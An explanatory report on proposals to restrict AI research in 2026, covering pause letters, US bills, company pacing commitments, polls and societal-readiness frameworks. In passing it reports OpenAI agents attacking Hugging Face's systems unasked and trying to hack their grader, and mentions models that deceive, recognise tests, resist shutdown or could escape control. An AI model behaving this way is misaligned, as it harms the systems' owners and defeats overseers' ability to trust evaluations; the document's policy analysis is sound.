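# Legal restriction of AI research as a precaution, and how ready societies are for widespread AI

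## What does it mean to restrict AI research, and what is the argument for doing so?

A legal restriction on AI research is a law or treaty that limits work on making artificial intelligence more capable, or the publication of such work. Supporters usually propose it together with limits on training, releasing and using large AI models, and people on both sides often call the whole package a "ban" or a "pause" on AI. These measures do different things, so an argument for one may not support another.

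The debate mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Many supporters of restriction want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a stricter definition that requires AI to be substantially smarter than humans at *all* such tasks, and the difference might matter in court.

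AI in late 2026 meets neither definition, but it already does part of AI research. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents (AI systems that plan and act through software tools with little supervision) succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. AI is weaker at judgement. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

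### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model begins with research ideas, such as a better training algorithm or a better way to choose data. Researchers test these ideas in small experiments and then in larger ones, because many that work at small scale fail at large scale. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) names three main drivers of AI progress: algorithms, data and compute (the computing power developers use).

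Next, developers collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data, and begin pre-training. The model at this point is a network of numerical connections called weights or parameters. It processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says pre-training is often the most computationally intensive stage. The usual measure of size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written in FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese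 model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or four million billion billion operations.

Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is unrefined. In post-training, developers train it further with selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate this with testing until the model meets their specifications. Some tests check for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons.

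Developers then combine the model with other components, such as a chat interface, web access and filters against harmful content. They may use the resulting system only inside the company or offer it to customers. In a closed-weight release, the developer keeps the model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own servers and can change the terms of access or withdraw access entirely. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run the model. The developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

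Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human involvement. A better model speeds up research, so the next one arrives sooner and speeds up research further. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for some 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Naam is sceptical of the wider trend and argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are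 Wrong*, using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can handle.

### Where each restriction applies

| Measure | Where it applies | What the law would forbid | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research restriction | Research ideas | Finding or publishing ways to make AI more capable | Running and selling existing models |
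| Cap on training compute | Training | Training runs above a set number of FLOP | Smaller runs, research, use |
| Licensing of releases | Between testing and release | Release without a regulator's prior approval | Research, training, use inside the company |
| Ban on public access | Use | Offering advanced AI to the general public | Research, training, use by developers and governments |
| Pause | Any of these steps | The stated activity, until a date or a condition | Everything else |

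Unlike a ban, a pause has a built-in end, but in practice the two can be much alike. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would stay in force until developers can build superintelligence safely, which the drafters think could take decades. This is technically a pause, but it could last for the rest of a mid-career researcher's working life.

The same draft proposes a compute cap that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the cap would prohibit developers from repeating some training they have already done, though people could keep using existing models.

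The argument for restricting research as well is that a cap on training compute limits the number of operations but not what a developer can get out of them. As algorithms and data improve, a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that, since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing while a model is in use. A cap on training compute does not count computing done while a model is in use. Scher therefore holds that chip controls and research restrictions would each fail without the other. The restricted research would include work that threatens the cap itself, such as methods for spreading one training run over many small sites. Scher also separates research that a treaty would ban from research that it would only monitor, but leaves open the important question of where to draw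 the line, which would determine whose work becomes a crime.

Licensing relies on testing, because a regulator who cannot tell what a model can do has little basis for approving it. Testing is currently a weak point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

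Limits on access come later still. Companies already impose some voluntarily. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. It is the same underlying model as the widely available Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards. Access rules don't restrict what a developer builds or uses internally, however, and METR's evidence on Anthropic included three internal models better than any the public had seen. If the danger lies in AI that speeds up AI research, a ban on public access would not stop developers from using it that way themselves. And no one can withdraw access to a dangerous model once its developer has published the weights.

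### From relinquishment to superintelligence

The idea of giving up a line of research for safety's sake is much older than today's AI models. In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for this in his *Wired* magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*. He named it "relinquishment" and discussed three technologies together: robotics (in which he included intelligent machines), genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

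He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but small groups might exploit the new technologies with knowledge alone. He thought defensive shields would arrive too late and be at least as dangerous to develop as the threats themselves, so the only realistic course left was "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". As precedents, he cited the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons and the conventions against biological and chemical weapons that followed. He expected that verifying compliance with an agreement would be difficult wherever forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and that it would require people to give up some privacy.

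Joy also reprinted a darker passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom Joy considered criminally insane, but Joy still saw some merit in the reasoning. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Without anyone seizing power, society comes to depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

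Critics replied within weeks. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on the website Extropy.org, called relinquishment unrealistic and said Joy had ignored earlier thinking on the subject.

Joy thought that the dangerous technologies would need no large facilities, but a frontier AI model needs a vast number of chips. Inspectors can count chips, which makes a cap on compute conceivable. Joy's description still fits algorithms, which are ideas that anyone can copy once they are public.

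Later writers narrowed the worry to AI. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that self-improving AI could quickly escape human oversight, and the discussion turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AGI, because an AGI able to automate AI research could lead to superintelligence sooner. By September 2026 the idea had moved from essays and open letters into bills before the British Parliament and the US Congress.

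### The argument in four premises

One version of the case for restriction starts from ordinary, everyday use of AI. It has four premises:

1. Societies are not ready for advanced AI to become commonplace.
2. Lawful, widespread access to it would lead to serious conflicts, either among people or between people and AI systems.
3. Humans would lose some of those conflicts.
4. A legal restriction would prevent this at an acceptable cost.

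The conclusion is that the law should restrict AI research.

The premise that societies are not ready for widespread AI is the easiest to check by ordinary observation. Societal readiness means a society's ability to avoid, absorb and recover from AI's harms while it adapts its institutions. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, so researchers can study how employers, schools and hospitals cope. Slow recovery from AI-assisted cyberattacks would support the premise, and evidence that defenders repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them would count against it. Even if societies are unready, a delay helps only if they use the time to prepare. If they learn to handle AI mainly by living with it, a halt would leave them about as unready as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the policymakers' problem an "evidence dilemma", because early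 action may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed.

The claim about conflict needs evidence that *lawful access* is the cause. If the worst incidents came from spies, thieves or experimental systems inside companies, the premise would be false even though AI was dangerous. There is little history of conflict between people and AI systems, so much of the argument is theoretical. Fighting is destructive, so two parties who foresee the outcome would usually both gain from a deal. One reason they may fail to reach a deal is a commitment problem, where at least one party cannot be trusted to keep it later. Evidence that AI systems keep agreements, or that courts could hold their owners to them, would weaken the premise.

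Whether humans would lose is harder to test, because only an actual defeat would settle the question. Researchers have to rely instead on laboratory experiments, models of conflict, and measurements of abilities such as working for long periods without supervision. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently but were improving in relevant areas. It also noted that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes reassuring test results weaker evidence of safety. The premise is only that humans would lose *some* conflicts. Losing a court case would hardly justify a ban, but a single irreversible loss of control might. Kaczynski's scenario does not fit the premise well, because humans in it lose control without any conflict.

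The last premise is that a restriction would work and would be worth its drawbacks. Evidence on whether it would work comes from earlier bans and from studies of detection and enforcement. Scher and colleagues concede that their own proposal would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead and open some routes to authoritarian abuse. Data can show how large such drawbacks are, but whether they are acceptable is partly a moral judgement. The precautionary principle (roughly, that a lack of full proof is no reason to leave a grave threat alone) is also relevant to that judgement.

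Someone who thinks each of the argument's four premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should think all four together are only about 41% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The argument may still hold, since people insure against much less likely disasters, and Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. But each premise needs its own evidence, however confident someone is in the others.

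A ban could also be justified by other risks, such as AI helping a terrorist to design a new pathogen or an unreliable system causing a catastrophic accident. These arguments do not depend on showing that humans would lose a conflict with machines. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that AI will pursue goals at odds with human interests, but they expect some people who do not share that fear to support a halt for reasons such as misuse, mass unemployment or the danger of war.

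The four premises also don't fully support their conclusion. They concern widespread, lawful access to AI, and the obvious remedy for that is to limit access. To justify restricting *research*, a supporter must add either that nobody could contain dangerous models once they existed, or that the danger begins inside the laboratory. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, makes a version of the first claim. It argues that containing such models would require monitoring even small clusters of chips able to run them, which may be prohibitively difficult, and that never training them would cost far less. This argument directly supports only a limit on training. The case for restricting research then depends on how quickly better algorithms would weaken that limit.

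## What restrictions have been proposed, and who supports or opposes them?

Proposals to restrict AI in late 2026 range from a permanent American ban on superintelligence to a 14-day wait that one company has imposed on itself. Nearly all of them target training, release or use. They affect research mostly through the word "development", which could cover laboratory experiments as well as finished products.

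### From open letters to a bill

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

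The request was narrower than is often assumed. The signatories wanted research to continue on making existing systems safer and easier to understand, and they did not want a pause on AI development in general. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and within four months Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks the letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that nobody in 2023 could say what they would do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about later systems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks this objection no longer applies because current models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. If researchers can learn much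 about the danger only from capable models, a good part of the time gained by halting AI well before it becomes dangerous would be wasted.

In October 2025 the same institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Prince Harry. The statement didn't specify how consensus or buy-in would be measured, or by whom, so the prohibition might never end. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, complained that no government could turn so vague a statement into policy, though two members of Congress tried within a year.

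### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

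The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and the two cover different systems. The ban forbids anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system need meet only one. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

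The first definition is much wider than the usual one, because a system need only *match* people, and only over a broad range. Current models already equal skilled people on many tests of mathematics and programming, so a prosecutor could argue that they qualify. A defence lawyer could answer that a broad range must include research judgement, where AI is still weak. The wording on easy modification adds another difficulty, because a developer would have to foresee what other people could do with its model.

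The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Read literally, the deception clause might outlaw models that companies already sell. Amodei complained that the models of 2023 could not deceive to any significant degree, which suggests that today's can. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems and hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors presumably intend something narrower, but a court would have to rely on the bill's wording.

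The bill's pause covers advanced AI, with a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute. That is two and a half times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and ten times the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release, which amounts to licensing.

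The pause has no fixed end date, and its length would depend on officials. A president who disliked the department could leave it unstaffed, which would prolong the pause, while one who wanted faster AI development could have a small staff write minimal rules and end the pause within months.

Anyone who violates or circumvents the ban or the pause, or tries to, could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

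The bill's effect on researchers depends mostly on what counts as development. Laboratory work aimed at building a superintelligent system would be a crime even if it failed, because the penalties cover attempts. The pause would stop experiments above the compute threshold but allow the small experiments where most ideas start. The sponsors' summary contains no ban on publishing an algorithm or working out a theory, both of which the draft treaty could restrict. Researchers could therefore publish a better training method during the pause, and every developer could use it as soon as the pause ended. Supporters who fear that better algorithms will undo a limit on compute have reason to consider the bill incomplete.

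### Bills short of a ban, and their prospects

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), written by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would let companies keep developing and releasing AI models but allow the federal government to restrict any model it found dangerous. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the responsible cabinet secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days. The secretary could renew it only on a new finding.

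If a final order directly followed a provisional one under the FRONTIER Act, the government could restrict a model for 135 days before having to justify the restriction again. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. The Sanders–Casar bill instead puts the burden on the developer, which would need approval before releasing anything. This difference matters most when little is known about a model, which would stay on the market under the FRONTIER Act but not under the Sanders–Casar bill.

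The July version of the FRONTIER Act also drew criticism from people who want more safety regulation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, points out that the bill would override state laws in California, New York and Illinois, although its own provisions might not survive review. The bill also sets up a confidential channel through which anyone may report an incident, but it doesn't protect whistleblowers, so an employee who used the channel could lose their job.

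Trahan has since been rewriting the draft. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. These requirements would affect research more directly than anything in the earlier draft, though they would make companies disclose the work rather than stop it. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

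Three other members of Congress, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. The act would limit how quickly AI capabilities may grow. Such a limit has an advantage over a cap on compute because it would also count gains from better algorithms, but it needs a measure of capability that developers cannot easily game.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress has passed strong federal safeguards, Noor reports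 in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. This would slow the supply of compute for running existing chatbots as well as for training frontier models.

None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026, and any not passed before the present Congress ends in early January will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, where the party balance will be more favourable. Democrats won the November midterm elections with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

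This is well short of the votes needed for a ban, even if every Democrat wanted one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join. Trump opposes controls of this kind, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every seat were filled and every member voted. Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel because it would take work from their own committees.

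A milder law is more likely to pass. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which hopes to reduce the dangers of AI while keeping the American lead. States may act before Congress does, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments.

### What the companies have done and proposed

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that AI was moving too fast for safety work to keep up. Amodei began this with the first of two essays on what he calls "pacing the frontier". He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that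 hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, similarly misaligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
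2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs help from governments, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He hoped that an extra year or two to work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

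Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed and promised to let in evaluators as well. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) also records support from Musk and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who tied his support to his own plan for an industry body that would test frontier models before release. Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and cited a delay that Meta had chosen.

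On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It does not require any pause in development, so a company could comply fully while training the largest model in history.

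The companies' own pauses have had more direct effects. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage and that they did not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and suspended the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that a short pause can give companies time for useful work. It is weaker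 evidence about a long pause, because researchers with an unsolved problem may make less progress in six years than engineers who already know what needs fixing make in six weeks.

Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely, although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he wants Congress to pass a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe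 ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a newly trained, more powerful model to help build its successor. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The waiting period is the most original of these proposals and the closest to a restriction on research. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exemption for safety work. During the wait, researchers can study the new model but can't use it to improve future frontier models. They can still use older models for that, and the rule doesn't restrict which topics they research.

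The effect of the wait depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve itself. If AI became so good at research that building a new model took no time, a 90-day wait would still limit a company to about four generations a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and a 14-day wait to 26. While building a frontier model still takes months, a 14-day wait makes little difference. The longer wait works as a safeguard against sudden acceleration, and Amodei presents it that way, comparing it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would do much less to slow steady progress led by people, and unless the law defined a new model carefully, a company could reduce the effect by improving many models in small steps.

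In an essay published a few hours after Amodei's, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor what its models do.

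As the main yardstick they suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next in a passage of *n* words, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. The measure improves smoothly and, unlike an exam, doesn't run out of hard questions. But the result depends on the passage and on how a model divides text into pieces, so figures from two companies are hard to compare. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes this difficulty and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't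 check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

The two companies agree that developers should have to meet conditions before going past certain levels of capability, but they disagree about who should decide. Amodei wants a law and public authorities that can block a model, while OpenAI's essay proposes standards shared among laboratories. It doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The proposal therefore doesn't solve the problem OpenAI describes in its account of September.

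### Objections from both directions

The Trump administration opposes restrictions mainly because it sees AI as a race. Speaking at the United Nations in September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He also said the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. On this view, any domestic restriction, even a slowdown, helps a rival. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump turned down Amodei's first proposal even though the heads of the leading American companies supported it. It is unclear whether China would keep to a shared limit, but Casar acknowledges that some people who resist a pause in the United States say they would accept one under an international agreement.

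Others distrust the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules only firms with large legal teams can satisfy let the established laboratories write the law and shut everyone else out. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's second essay, also reports his complaint that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects a commercial motive, since spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best way to sell AI. Anthropic had earlier called for a pause days after filing confidentially to go public, and Scientific American reported that sceptics saw its warnings as business strategy.

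The charge about lawyers has some merit. An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one, and a company about to sell shares gains from a reputation for both power and prudence. But some facts don't fit the charge well. Amodei describes six weeks as a very substantial delay, because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. He also opposes two protections that an established company would normally want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield AI companies from lawsuits. A selfish motive would not make the proposal wrong, but it would be a reason to look closely at the details, such as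 whether a threshold exempts small developers.

Le Pogam's worry about regulators is harder to answer, and it is more serious for stronger restrictions. An agency that can delay one model for 90 days and must defend the order in court has limited room to abuse its power. There is much more room for abuse when a department must approve every advanced model in the country and its rules are enforced with prison terms. A government might use such a department to favour its friends or to keep the best AI for itself.

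Many other critics think pacing doesn't go nearly far enough. Casar answered Amodei's second essay by writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports much of what Amodei asks for but thinks that Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate and that its strategy speeds up the race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead also accelerates the field. The disagreement is over whether careful engineering can make superintelligence safe. If so, a ban would give up large benefits. Otherwise, a 90-day wait would only postpone the disaster.

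Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, takes a position between the two. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban and asked for a more measured approach. He had earlier urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

### What the public wants

Polls show that most Americans are uneasy about the speed of AI, but support for any particular restriction depends heavily on the options pollsters offer. In an AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% said the pace of AI was "too fast", but the question did not measure support for any law.

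A Quinnipiac University poll that offered slowing and pausing as separate options found that 47% wanted AI development to slow down and 30% wanted it to pause. Supporters of restriction can accurately report that 77% want AI to go slower than it does now, while opponents can accurately report that 70% did not choose a pause. If the poll had offered only a pause or no pause, some of the people who chose "slow down" would probably have chosen the pause, and reported support for a pause would have been higher without any change in opinion.

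A ban sounds more acceptable when it can be lifted. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only those who said "never" clearly support a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. The others might prefer the 2025 statement, or even Amodei's thresholds, depending on what they would accept as proof.

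The November exit poll is even weaker evidence about any of these measures. Voters who said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their vote might have feared superintelligence, losing a job or a higher electricity bill, and only the fear of superintelligence has much to do with AI research.

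## How unprepared are societies for widespread advanced AI, and would more time help?

The scientific assessments of 2026 broadly agree that most societies are adopting AI faster than they are preparing for its harms. A halt to AI research would not necessarily help, because governments, schools and employers may be unable to prepare for AI they have not yet encountered.

### How to measure readiness

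The same AI model can do much more damage in some places than in others. One that finds flaws in software is more dangerous where hospitals are slow to install security updates. Developers test models before release, but they rarely examine the societies that will receive them. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do so, adapted from research on how communities withstand disasters. An assessor chooses the qualities that should make a country resilient, then looks for figures that indirectly measure each one.

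The framework has three parts. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy dependence on digital services. Coping capacity covers the resources a country can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency teams and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce a risk over years, such as training more security specialists.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia for two risks: cyberattacks, and chemical or biological attacks. For cyberattacks they found figures such as these:

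| Part of the framework | Indicator | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | People who use the internet | 97.1% |
| Vulnerability | Businesses with ten or more employees that had a cyber incident | 30.5%, against an average of 19.5% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
| Coping capacity | Security professionals, estimated from the number of programmers on the website GitHub | 1.8 million programmers, 19th in the world |
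| Coping capacity | Response to incidents | A national centre that works around the clock and shares data on threats with industry |
| Adaptive capacity | Businesses that report taking preventive measures | 70% |
| Adaptive capacity | Government bodies that met the required security practices | 15% in 2024 |

The last figure, 15%, is the most worrying, yet the same assessment reports that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index. A country can evidently have admirable strategies and agencies while most of its government bodies fail to do what the rules require. The 15% is probably a better guide than the index ranking, because it reflects the defences an attacker would actually face.

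Some of the other indicators are weak. Most programmers are not security specialists, so their number is a poor measure of how many people could respond to an attack. The assessors recorded a B− for Australia's plan against chemical and biological incidents, a grade given by "Claude", presumably Anthropic's model, which had compared the plan with a NATO standard.

Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score and could not judge whether it was ready, because they had not defined how resilient a country ought to be or collected the same data for other countries. They could only identify places where it might improve, such as medical stockpiles and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which Australian law did not require. Anyone who proposes a pause "until society is ready" would have to decide what counts as ready, and there is no agreed standard for this.

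The framework also omits loss of control over AI, the danger that most worries supporters of a ban. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but found the available definitions too undeveloped to measure a country's readiness for it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), a later paper, extends the framework to AI agents and to what individual companies contribute, and again uses a single illustrative case.

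### Where a society can intervene

Indicators can reveal a weakness without showing what to do about it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) instead approaches readiness by following the steps through which AI leads to harm. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, and this causes an initial harm, which then has a wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff, gets into the company's network, and sells weapon designs to a foreign state.

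Restrictions on research, training and release act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the last three:

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer could hide its staff's contact details, and the state could make punishment more likely.
- Defence makes the initial harm less likely once someone tries. The company could train its staff to spot false emails and let very few people open sensitive files.
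- Remedy limits the damage after the harm has occurred. The company could keep misleading documents on its servers, so that a thief would not know which designs were real.

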